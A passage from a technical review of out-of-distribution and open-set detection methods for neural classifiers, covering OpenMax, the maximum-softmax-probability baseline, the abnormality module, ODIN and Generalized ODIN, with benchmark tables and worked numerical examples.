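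They also state that OpenMax is unlikely to reject unknown classes that are fine-grained variants of known ones. For example, a new species of shark produces nearly the same pattern of logits as a known species. OpenMax often rejected known-class images that the network had misclassified, especially pictures with several objects. It rejected a photograph of an agama lizard and a jeep, but accepted separate crops of the lizard and the jeep. A rejection can therefore mean that an image shows an unknown class or that it has an unusual composition.

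### Generating examples of the unknown

OpenMax calculates a score for the unknown class from the amounts it subtracts from the known classes' scores. In *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) instead trained a network on artificial examples of the unknown class. They made these with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to turn random numbers into images while a second network learns to tell those images from real ones. Their generator also received a code for the desired class. After training, they gave it mixtures of class codes to produce images between classes. They kept the images that the original classifier did not assign to the class with the largest share in the mixture. They then trained a new classifier with these images as an extra class and applied the Weibull correction to it.

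Generative OpenMax assumes that unknown classes share features with known ones, as handwritten characters do with one another. A generator trained on the digits 2 to 7 produced some images resembling 8 and 9. In tests on MNIST digits and a larger set of handwritten symbols, Generative OpenMax had a consistently higher F-measure than OpenMax, and its accuracy on unknown symbols was up to about 10 percentage points higher. On MNIST, a softmax classifier trained with the artificial class but without a Weibull fit did about as well as OpenMax, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the generated examples.

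On ImageNet, Ge and colleagues found no obvious improvement. Some mixtures of natural images had implausible colours and shapes, and others looked like a single known class. The approach needed a generator that could produce believable new objects, and the generators of 2017 could do this for handwritten symbols but not for photographs.

### Is a good classifier enough?

Many later open-set methods reported large gains over a thresholded softmax. Vaze and colleagues suspected that the softmax results came from poorly trained networks. On the standard small benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting unknown ones.

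Their test on TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, shows how much training matters. The softmax baseline's usual published AUROC was 57.7%, from a network trained for only 30 passes through the data. A network of the same design reached 83.0% with longer training, stronger random alterations of the training images and the largest logit as the score. One of the best specialised methods had a published AUROC of 78.2%, which rose to 82.5% when Vaze and colleagues improved its training in the same way. On ImageNet the correlation was weaker, at 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

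These comparisons involved methods newer than OpenMax. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) tested OpenMax itself on three divisions of ImageNet. They used a more modern network, ResNet-50, and measured distances between features instead of logits. The table gives the share of known-class images that each method accepted and labelled correctly when it accepted 10% of unknown images.

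| Known and unknown classes | Largest softmax probability | Largest logit | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs; unrelated things such as vehicles and food | 55% | 66% | 62% |
| Some dogs; other four-legged animals | 44% | 50% | 42% |
| Mixed classes; similar mixed classes | 54% | 52% | 55% |

OpenMax clearly beat the softmax only when the unknown classes were very different from the known ones. Under a stricter threshold that accepted 1% of those very different images, OpenMax reached 55%, the largest logit 50% and the softmax 32%. These results agree with Bendale and Boult's own account of where the method fails, since distance from a class mean cannot help when unknown images lie as close to it as known ones. OpenMax also had the advantage of being tuned on images from outside the known classes, while the other two scores had no settings to tune. The best tail sizes for these networks were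 750 and 1,000, far from the original 20, and Bisgin and colleagues concluded that the search for a tail size must be repeated for every new dataset.

Boult has since moved away from Weibull fits. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, a paper he co-wrote, point out that a fit to a few extreme distances is sensitive to mislabelled training images, and that a single one can dominate it. GHOST instead records the mean $\mu_{k,m}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{k,m}$ of every feature m for each class k. For an image with features $\varphi_m$ and predicted class k, it adds up the deviations and divides the top logit $z_k$ by the total:

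$$\gamma = \frac{z_k}{\sum_m |\varphi_m - \mu_{k,m}| / \sigma_{k,m}}.$$

An image with a large logit but unusual features therefore gets a low score. Users don't have to choose a tail size or distance measure, and each training image affects only an average and a spread. Across several ImageNet networks and four sets of unknown images, Rabinowitz and colleagues report statistically significant improvements over earlier post-hoc methods, including scores based on the largest softmax probability and the largest logit.

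## How much does the largest softmax probability reveal?

OpenMax alters a network's output before deciding whether to reject an input. In October 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested how much the unaltered output reveals. Their detection score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the network gives to its predicted class:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i p_i(x).$$

The truck photograph with probabilities of 4%, 11% and 84% has an MSP of 84%. Chow's rule puts a threshold on the same quantity, but its proof assumes the probabilities are exactly right. Hendrycks and Gimpel argued that softmax probabilities are poor estimates of confidence but can still be useful for detection. They tested how well the score separates a classifier's correct answers from its errors, and ID inputs from OOD inputs.

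### Ranking without calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should correctly label about 80% of the images for which its largest probability is 80%. A detector only needs familiar inputs to score higher than unfamiliar ones, whatever the scores are. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) gives an example for error detection. Suppose a model gives 90% to every correct answer and 80% to every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, since its 80% answers are never right, but any threshold between the two values perfectly separates correct answers from wrong ones.

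Hendrycks and Gimpel's clearest case was an MNIST network given images of random Gaussian noise. The noise images had an average MSP of 91%, which is far too high as a measure of confidence that they show a particular digit. But the AUROC was 90%, meaning that a randomly chosen digit had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time. This is possible because most real digits have an MSP even closer to 100%.

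*Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, by Begon and Geurts, shows the same pattern in photographs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, about three quarters of the CIFAR-10 test images had an MSP of at least 99.7%, while the median for TinyImageNet was 88.8%. A threshold of 88.8% therefore accepts half of the TinyImageNet images. Raising it to 99.7% rejects more than three quarters of them, but also rejects about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images. A sensible threshold therefore depends on the scores of familiar inputs, not on how high the percentage seems.

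The exponential in the softmax is one reason the top probabilities are so high. In the truck example, raising the largest logit from 4 to 6 increases the top probability from 84% to 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the softmax as a smooth approximation of a function that gives 1 to the largest logit and 0 to the rest. The softmax therefore rarely produces near-equal probabilities, even for inputs that belong to none of the classes.

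*Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) describes softmax saturation, in which some ID and OOD inputs all get a top probability of exactly 1.0, so the score cannot rank them. In single-precision arithmetic, rounding causes this once the largest logit exceeds the others by about 17.

### Finding the classifier's errors

On the first task, the MSP separated correctly classified images from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 97% for MNIST, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100. Misclassified images still had high MSPs, averaging 86% for MNIST, 80% for CIFAR-10 and 66% for CIFAR-100. With errors as the positive class, the AUPR for CIFAR-10 was 43%, compared with 5% for random guessing. The images with the lowest MSPs included far more errors than a random sample would, but also many correctly classified images.

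The score also worked on text. Its AUROC was 82% for a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and 96% for a network that labels each word in a newspaper article with its part of speech.

Researchers still use the MSP for this purpose. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that more elaborate scores rarely find errors better than the MSP and similarly simple scores do. Plaut and colleagues applied the MSP to 14 chatbot language models answering multiple-choice questions. The average AUROC ranged from 52% for the least accurate model, Falcon 7B, to 86% for the most accurate, GPT-4 Turbo. AUROC rose with accuracy across the models (correlation 0.83), but calibration did not improve significantly.

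Results on specialised questions can be much weaker. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), the largest option probability predicted whether the language model Qwen answered correctly with an AUROC of 73.6% in English and 64.8% in Arabic. For another model, Jais, the figures were 61.5% and 59.5%.

### Finding unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel used images, text and speech for the second task. The table gives some of their results, with the average MSP of the OOD inputs.

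| Training data | OOD inputs | Average MSP of OOD inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN, photographs of 397 kinds of scene | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 56% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
| MNIST | Omniglot, handwritten characters | 86% | 96% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST | notMNIST, letters in printed typefaces | 92% | 85% |
| Film reviews | Customer reviews of products | 62% | 95% |
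| News stories on 40 subjects | Stories on 12 other subjects | 47% | 95% |
| Messages from 15 internet newsgroups | Messages from five other newsgroups | 65% | 75% |
| Newspaper articles | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newspaper articles | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |
| English speech | The same speech with eight kinds of background noise | 52–60% | 98–100% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 64% | 85% |

All the AUROCs differed from chance with high statistical significance, but this is little evidence of how useful the detector is, since even a small difference can be significant in a large sample. On a rough grading scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offered and called debatable, an AUROC above 90% is excellent and one between 60% and 70%, like the weblog result, is poor.

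The speech-recognition network labels short stretches of a recording with speech sounds, but at most moments it confidently outputs a "blank" symbol instead. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore removed the blank's logit before computing the softmax. The added noise left the speakers clearly audible to people but more than doubled the network's errors, so rejecting the noisy recordings would have been useful.

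They describe the ID inputs inconsistently, in one passage as only the correctly classified test inputs and in another as the whole test set. The AUPR baselines for Gaussian noise fit the first description. Both test sets have 10,000 images, but the baseline is 49% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100, where the network misclassifies more images. Leaving out misclassified images makes detection look easier, because those images tend to have low MSPs.

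The results also depended heavily on the classifier. The first version of Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper used a narrower network trained for 31 passes through the data, while the final version used a wider one trained for 50. The change lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's average MSP on Gaussian noise from 98% to 77% and raised the AUROC from 84% to 97%. For CIFAR-100 against SUN, the AUROC rose from 80% to 91% while the classifier's error rate fell from 25.1% to 20.7%. Both versions used the same score, so part of a detector's measured performance comes from the classifier. Vaze and colleagues found the same pattern in open-set recognition five years later.

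### What the weak cases have in common

In most of the weak cases, the OOD inputs share the features that the network uses to tell its classes apart. Printed letters are made of strokes much like those in digits. Weblogs are closer in style to newspaper articles than tweets are, which is how Hendrycks and Gimpel explain the gap between 61% and 80%. They included the newsgroup test to check inputs similar to the training data.

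Resemblance as a person would judge it only partly explains these results. Omniglot's characters are handwritten, like MNIST's digits, but the MSP detected them better than it detected printed letters. Gaussian noise looks nothing like a digit, yet its AUROC was lower than Omniglot's. Uniform noise, in which every pixel value in a range is equally likely, reached 99%. Across these MNIST tests, the higher the average MSP of the OOD images, the lower the AUROC. Detection depends on how much more probability the network assigns to one label than to the others, and that difference can be large even for an input that resembles nothing in the training set, as the fooling images had shown.

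Li and colleagues tested whether scores based on the logits, including the MSP, can distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one whose label is uncertain. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. The scores separated these photographs from images outside ImageNet's classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. ImageNet networks were also so confident about pictures of striped textures, which are unfamiliar inputs, that the scores did no better than chance at detecting them.

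They found a similar failure in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on its own test data. Its FPR95 was above 95% on one other collection of sentence pairs and above 92% on a second. A detector that accepted 95% of inputs at random would have an FPR95 of 95%.

Some of these failures may be harmless. A weblog still consists of nouns and verbs, which the network may label correctly. Under the definitions in the survey by Yang and colleagues, weblogs and English speech with background noise are covariate shift, while printed letters and new newsgroup topics are semantic shift. Hendrycks and Gimpel counted both kinds as OOD, so their results mix inputs that a classifier should reject with inputs that it might handle well.

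Reducing an input to one number also discards information, because many changes to a network's features leave the maximum softmax probability (MSP) almost the same. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, call this a structural blind spot. Even a change that makes a picture's features highly unusual goes undetected if it does not affect the MSP.

### A name and a common test

The term "out-of-distribution" predates the detection problem. Bengio, Bastien and colleagues used it in *Deep Learners Benefit More from Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2011) for extra training data, such as distorted characters, that improved a handwriting recogniser. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), a list of open research problems, mentioned "detecting out-of-distribution failures of a model" and proposed building a speech recogniser whose confidence stays accurate on noisy and accented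 recordings.

Salehi and colleagues, including Hendrycks, credit the October 2016 paper with coining "out-of-distribution detection". Begon and Geurts credit it with coining "out-of-distribution", but that term already appears in the 2011 title. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the full phrase in their first version, but still called the second task "abnormality and normality detection" there. They renamed it "in- and out-of-distribution detection" in the final version, published at a machine-learning conference in 2017.

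The paper also made detectors easier to compare. According to Salehi and colleagues, earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary datasets. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead paired public classification datasets, so anyone with a trained CIFAR-10 network could repeat the test by downloading a second dataset.

Hendrycks and Gimpel chose the threshold-free metrics AUROC and AUPR over accuracy, which can mislead when one kind of input is rare. If 99% of inputs are familiar, a detector that accepts every input is 99% accurate but detects none of the unfamiliar ones.

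### The abnormality module

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a second method to show that the MSP could be beaten. They called it the abnormality module, and it works as follows:

1. Train a classifier together with a decoder, a second set of layers that tries to reconstruct the original input from the classifier's hidden features. Both learn only from ID data.
2. Freeze the classifier and the decoder, so that their weights no longer change.
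3. For each input, subtract the reconstruction and square the differences.
4. Train a small additional network on clean and deliberately distorted training examples, using this reconstruction error. Its output is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how normal the input is.

For instance, a decoder trained only on English speech should reconstruct clean English speech better than speech mixed with traffic noise. The additional network learns which patterns of error are normal, so nobody has to choose a formula for combining the errors.

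For speech, the distorted training examples contained three kinds of artificial noise at various volumes. The tests used eight kinds of realistic noise, such as airport and restaurant noise, and a set of Chinese recordings. Average AUROC rose from 80% with the MSP to 97% with the module. The largest gains were on noises that the MSP had detected poorly, with AUROC rising from 68% to 95% for restaurant noise and from 70% to 98% for car noise. For Chinese speech, it rose from 79% to 90%.

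The 80% average comes from a different network from the one in the earlier speech tests, where the MSP scored 98% or more on every noise. Noise had more than doubled the earlier network's errors, but this network's error rate was 29.69% on clean speech and averaged 30.43% on distorted speech. Its softmax probabilities were therefore a much weaker sign of distortion. The module could still detect the distortion, even though the classifier handled these recordings almost as well as clean ones. A user who only wants to avoid wrong answers would gain little from rejecting them.

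On MNIST, where its distorted training examples were blurred, rotated and noisy digits, the module raised the average AUROC from 93% to 100%. The comparison favours the module in both experiments, because only the module learned from examples of abnormal inputs. The speech noises in the test differed from those in training, but one of the five MNIST test sets was Gaussian noise, and the module had trained on digits with Gaussian noise added.

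### Why the simpler score became the baseline

The MSP became the standard baseline for OOD detection, while the module had little visible influence. When Salehi and colleagues summarise the paper in their survey, they describe the MSP but not the module, even though Hendrycks was one of them.

Convenience is the most likely explanation. Begon and Geurts point out that computing the MSP requires no data and no change to the network. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a classifier "can conveniently double" as an OOD detector. By contrast, the module requires a decoder, two stages of training and distortions suited to the type of data. Blurring and rotation make sense for digits but not for newsgroup messages.

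Hendrycks and Gimpel also asked later researchers to use the MSP as a baseline. Because classifiers would improve, they advised researchers to compute the MSP on their own classifier and compare new methods with that result, rather than with the exact figures in the paper. Almost anyone could do this easily, and using the same classifier removed the differences between networks that had changed the paper's own results by more than ten percentage points. Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended testing on text as well as images, since a method that works on images might fail on other data.

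The evidence for the module was narrower because Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on speech and handwritten digits but not on CIFAR photographs, which became the usual test for OOD detectors. Varied photographs are harder to reconstruct than digits. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that expressive autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it, can reconstruct OOD inputs with low error too. A decoder that can reconstruct photographs well may therefore reconstruct unfamiliar ones too well to help detect them. This probably also held the approach back, although the module's additional network might have learned to compensate.

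*Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) later had the decoder reconstruct a classifier's activation vector instead of the image. This made detection much worse when the score was the ordinary squared error, but performance improved in every setting with a normalised version of the distance. The paper concluded that semantic features suit the method better than images do.

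### Ideas left for others

Hendrycks and Gimpel presented both methods as starting points and suggested several directions for further work. One was to summarise each layer's activity and pass the summaries, in order, to a recurrent network, which processes sequences and might learn to recognise unusual patterns. Another was to estimate the probability that a detection is correct, instead of giving a score that only ranks inputs.

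They also tried other statistics of the softmax output. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution measures how far the probabilities are from being equal across all C classes:

$$D(p \,\|\, u) = \log C + \sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \log p_i.$$

This score uses every softmax probability, whereas the maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses only the largest. In the first version of the paper, it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against Gaussian noise from 84% to 93%. The final version reports only that the score's results were highly correlated with those of the MSP.

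Hendrycks and Gimpel also suggested comparing an input with individual examples of the same predicted class. If the distance between them is abnormally large, the input may be OOD even when its top probability is high. They did not specify which layer of the network to measure this distance in. OpenMax had already used distances in the logits, measured from class means rather than individual examples, but Hendrycks and Gimpel did not include it in their experiments.

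## What does ODIN add to the softmax baseline?

In June 2017, Liang and colleagues proposed ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks". Like the MSP, ODIN scores an image by the largest softmax probability of an ordinary trained classifier, but first it changes the image very slightly and divides the logits by a large number. In one of the original tests, these two steps lowered the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

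### The algorithm

ODIN has two settings, a temperature T and a step size ε. The temperature enters the softmax as a divisor of every logit:

$$p_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)/T}}.$$

With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. For each image x, ODIN works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on x and note the predicted class ŷ.
2. Compute the gradient of $\log p_{\hat y}(x;T)$ with respect to the input. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, which measures how fast the log of the top probability changes as that value changes.
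3. Move every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the top probability: $\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x;T))$.
4. Run the classifier on the changed image and take $\max_i p_i(\tilde x;T)$ as the detection score.
5. Accept x if the score is above the threshold, and keep the class that the network predicted for the original image.

ODIN uses the changed image only to compute the score, so the classifier's predictions stay the same. The method works on an already trained network and adds one gradient calculation and a second run of that network.

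Before ODIN, researchers had raised the softmax temperature to train one network on another's softened outputs, and had adjusted it to calibrate a classifier's probabilities. The pixel step comes from a method of making adversarial examples, which lowers the probability of the correct class to make the network misclassify the image. ODIN steps in the opposite direction to raise the probability of the class the network predicted, so it needs no label.

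The steps are tiny. The largest that Liang and colleagues tried was 0.004 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, where neighbouring levels in an ordinary digital image are about 0.0039 apart.

### Why a large temperature changes the ranking

Dividing an image's logits by T flattens the probabilities but never changes which class comes first. For the truck photograph with logits of 1, 2 and 4, a temperature of 1,000 gives 33.29%, 33.32% and 33.39%. These numbers are useless as measures of confidence, but detection depends on how images rank against one another, and the temperature changes that ranking.

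For a small number u, $e^u$ is approximately 1 + u. When T is much larger than the logits, each exponential is therefore close to $1 + f_i/T$. Writing $f_{\max}$ for the largest logit and $\bar f$ for the mean of all C logits gives

$$\max_i p_i(x;T) \approx \frac{1 + f_{\max}/T}{C\,(1 + \bar f/T)} \approx \frac{1}{C}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max} - \bar f}{T}\right).$$

Because C and T are the same for every image, to first order the maximum softmax probability at a large temperature ranks images by the gap between the largest logit and the mean logit.

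This ranking can reverse the one given by the MSP. Suppose a three-class network gives image A logits of 6, 5 and −5, and image B logits of 3, 0 and 0. The mean logit is 2 for A and 1 for B, so the largest logit exceeds the mean by 4 for A and by 2 for B.

| Temperature | Top probability, image A (6, 5, −5) | Top probability, image B (3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 57.4% | 57.6% |
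| 10 | 44.7% | 40.3% |
| 1,000 | 33.47% | 33.40% |

At T = 1, image A loses a lot of probability to the class whose logit is one point below the highest. Its third logit, 11 points below the highest, makes almost no difference because the exponential is already close to zero. A large temperature gives each logit's distance from the highest the same weight, so the very low third logit now raises A's score. The two images switch order at a temperature of about 3.

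Whether the new order is better depends on whether familiar images tend to resemble image A or image B. Liang and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network's logits for a photograph of a dog and a cropped TinyImageNet picture. The dog photograph raised the "cat" logit nearly as high as the "dog" logit, while the vehicle logits were far lower. The TinyImageNet picture had one fairly large logit, and the rest were close together. Image A resembles the dog photograph, with one class close behind the top one and another far below, and image B resembles the TinyImageNet picture. OpenMax had already used the fact that real photographs raise the logits of related classes together, and ODIN gets part of the same information from a simple average.

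Liang and colleagues made the argument more precise by keeping one more term of the approximation. Let $U_1$ be the average difference between the top logit and each of the others, and $U_2$ the average of the squared differences. The softmax score then rises and falls with

$$U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}.$$

For image A, $U_1$ is 6 and $U_2$ is 61. For image B, they are 3 and 9. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, CIFAR-10 images tended to have a larger $U_1$ than OOD images, which helps detection. But among images with the same $U_1$, the CIFAR-10 images tended to have a larger $U_2$ because their remaining logits were more spread out, and a larger $U_2$ lowers the score. Raising T shrinks this penalty, and little of it remained above a temperature of about 100. They also proved that, without the pixel step, as T increases the error approaches the value obtained by ranking images on $U_1$ alone.

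If only $U_1$ affects the ranking in the high-temperature limit, a detector can skip the softmax and compute $U_1$ directly. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) proposed this quantity as a score called LogitGap. (This is a different Liang from the one who worked on ODIN.) By their theorem, LogitGap is at least as good as a softmax score once the temperature T exceeds 2(C − 1), and they expect its advantage to grow with T. The 2017 proof implies that the advantage shrinks, because the two rankings become identical as T increases.

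The practical version of LogitGap averages over only the highest logits, by default the top 20% of classes, because the lowest ones overlap heavily between familiar and unfamiliar images. For a ten-class network, that means the top two logits. ODIN's large temperature instead gives the least likely classes as much weight as the runner-up.

Other results also favour small temperatures in some settings. *Solution for OOD-CV Workshop SSB Challenge 2024 (Open-Set Recognition Track)* (2024), an entry in a competition on detecting new classes, settled on a temperature of 1.1. Even in the original experiments, T = 1 worked best on all three networks when the OOD images came from classes similar to the known ones.

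### What the pixel step adds

Step 3 moves every pixel value by the same amount, each in its favourable direction. If the gradient entry for a pixel value is $g_k$, moving that value by ε raises the log of the top probability by about $\varepsilon |g_k|$. Adding up all the pixel values gives

$$\log p_{\hat y}(\tilde x;T) \approx \log p_{\hat y}(x;T) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x;T) \rVert_1,$$

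where the 1-norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For an input of three numbers with a gradient of (0.5, −2, 1), the 1-norm is 3.5, and a step of 0.01 raises the log-probability by about 0.035.

ODIN's input perturbation raises every image's score, so it helps only if in-distribution (ID) images gain more than out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which requires them to have larger gradients. Liang and colleagues measured the 1-norm of the gradient for a CIFAR-10 network at a temperature of 1,000 and found that it tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for most of the OOD images. The difference remained when they compared images with the same softmax score. The perturbation can therefore put an ID and an OOD image that had the same score on different sides of the threshold.

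Liang and colleagues observed this on particular networks and datasets but did not prove it. Cropped LSUN scenes were an exception. When these were the OOD images, the best step size for all three CIFAR-10 networks was zero. Large steps made detection worse on other datasets too, probably because the first-order approximation stops being accurate.

The two parts of ODIN fit together, as a little more algebra shows. The gradient of the log of the top probability is a weighted sum over the other classes:

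$$\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x;T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j \neq \hat y} p_j(x;T)\,\nabla_x (f_{\hat y} - f_j).$$

At T = 1, an image with a top probability of almost 100% has almost nothing left for the other $p_j$, so its gradient is close to zero and the step barely changes its score. Many familiar images are in this position. At a high temperature every $p_j$ is close to 1/C, and the gradient no longer vanishes for confident predictions. Combining this with the earlier approximation, ODIN at a high temperature ranks images by roughly

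$$(f_{\max} - \bar f) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x (f_{\max} - \bar f) \rVert_1.$$

This is the logit gap plus a term that is larger when the gap is more sensitive to the pixel values. The temperature no longer appears in the formula, which agrees with the finding that its exact value hardly matters once it is large.

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) credits ODIN with introducing gradients to OOD detection, but notes that ODIN's final score still comes from the network's output. The paper's detector, GradNorm, uses the size of a gradient with respect to the network's weights, instead of the pixels, as the score. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022) questions gradient-based scores. According to *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024), it argues that the network's hidden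 features already contain most of the useful information.

That summary also credits ODIN with the intuition that OOD inputs are more sensitive, but Liang and colleagues observed larger gradients on ID images. Which inputs have larger gradients depends on which gradient one measures. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) measured gradients layer by layer inside the network and found them markedly larger for OOD images.

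Some recent detectors keep ODIN's pixel step without the rest of the method. *VMF-GOS* (2026) applies the step, then computes an energy score from the changed image's logits instead of a softmax score. *AdaSCALE* (2025) perturbs only a few unimportant or random pixels and measures how much the network's strongest activations shift.

### The original experiments

Liang and colleagues trained two main kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier layers as well as the one just before it, had error rates of 4.8% on CIFAR-10 and 22.4% on CIFAR-100. The Wide ResNet, which has fewer but wider layers, had error rates of 3.7% and 19.9%. The OOD images included random noise, scenes from the iSUN dataset, and pictures from TinyImageNet and LSUN that were cropped or shrunk to CIFAR's size.

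The table gives a selection of the results as FPR95.

| Network and training data | OOD images | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN, shrunk | 83.3% | 44.0% |
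| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| DenseNet, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

ODIN had a lower FPR95 than the MSP in all of these pairings, but the size of the improvement varied greatly, partly because of the network. On cropped TinyImageNet images, ODIN removed almost nine tenths of the DenseNet's false acceptances but only two fifths of the Wide ResNet's. The Wide ResNet's AUROC rose only slightly, from 92.9% to 94.2%.

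Similarity between the datasets accounts for more of the difference in detection performance, which tended to get worse as the datasets became more alike. Liang and colleagues measured similarity with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two collections of images that is zero when their distributions match. Cropped TinyImageNet pictures had a distance of 0.41 from CIFAR-100, and shrunken ones 0.088. Shrinking a picture keeps its overall layout, as in CIFAR images, while cropping leaves only a patch of an object or scene.

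The last row of the table comes from a test in which the in-distribution and OOD images were meant to be as alike as possible. Liang and colleagues split CIFAR-100 at random, training networks on 80 of its classes and using the other 20 as OOD. ODIN lowered the DenseNet's FPR95 by only three percentage points, and the improvement was similarly small for two Wide ResNets. To explain why ODIN helped so little, they compared an image of an apple, from a training class, with one of a red pepper, from a held-out class. The network gave the two images very similar logits, with the second and third highest close to the highest in both, and temperature scaling cannot separate images whose logits match.

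ODIN also tends to give low scores to images that the classifier gets wrong. At the threshold that accepts 80% of the CIFAR-10 test set, the DenseNet was 98.5% accurate on the accepted images and about 82% accurate on the rest.

### Tuning on the answer

For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images and tried ten temperatures and 21 step sizes on them. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 and tested it on the dataset's remaining images. Because the tuning and test images came from the same dataset, ODIN's settings could be fitted to the kind of input it would later have to reject. The MSP has no settings to tune, so it didn't benefit from these images. Someone who uses ODIN to catch unexpected inputs wouldn't have such images to tune on.

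Liang and colleagues addressed this concern in an appendix. They tuned ODIN on one OOD dataset, tested it on another, and concluded that the choice of tuning set appeared not to matter. This was mostly true for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet. Five of the six alternative tuning sets gave the same 4.3% on cropped TinyImageNet as tuning on that dataset itself, because the search generally led to the same settings, a temperature of 1,000 and a step of 0.0014.

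Cropped LSUN was the exception, because the best step size for it was zero. Tuning ODIN on it raised the FPR95 from 7.5% to 14.9% for shrunken TinyImageNet images and from 6.3% to 12.6% for iSUN. Both were still far below the MSP's 40.7% and 37.2%.

This reply applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because the experiment included no near-OOD images. Every tuning set consisted of noise or of images from the same few collections, cropped or shrunk by the same procedures, and both networks had been trained on CIFAR-10. For the DenseNet trained on 80 classes, the best settings were T = 1 with a step of 0.0002 when the OOD images were the other 20 classes, and T = 1,000 with a step of at least 0.002 for every other set of photographs. Tuning on one kind of OOD input can therefore produce settings that are quite wrong for the other.

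Some later work still tunes ODIN's settings. For example, *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) evaluates ODIN over a grid of temperatures and step sizes and reports the best ones.

### Generalized ODIN

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the need for OOD data. They replaced the fixed temperature with a divisor that the network learns to compute for each image, and they chose the step size using only ID images.

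Their starting point is the closed-set assumption. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of class y on the condition that the image is in-distribution. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$p(y \mid \text{ID}, x) = \frac{p(y, \text{ID} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)}.$$

Suppose an odd image has only a 10% chance of being in-distribution, and a 9% chance of being both in-distribution and a truck. The classifier assigns "truck" a probability of 0.09/0.1, or 90%, even though both numbers are small. The numerator, 0.09, would be a better detection score than the quotient.

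Generalized ODIN gives the network the same structure by making each logit a quotient, $f_i(x) = h_i(x)/g(x)$. The network calculates the divisor $g(x)$, a number between 0 and 1, from its penultimate-layer features, and it acts as a temperature for that image. The numerator $h_i(x)$ measures how well the features match class $i$. In the version that proved most robust, $h_i(x)$ is the cosine of the angle between the features and a learned vector for the class. Training uses the ordinary classification loss on the quotients. At test time, the detection score is the largest numerator.

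For example, suppose one image has a top numerator of 0.8 and a divisor of 0.08, and another has a top numerator of 0.2 and a divisor of 0.02. Both have a top logit of 10. If their other numerators are zero, the softmax gives both images the same probabilities, but they can still be distinguished by their top numerators.

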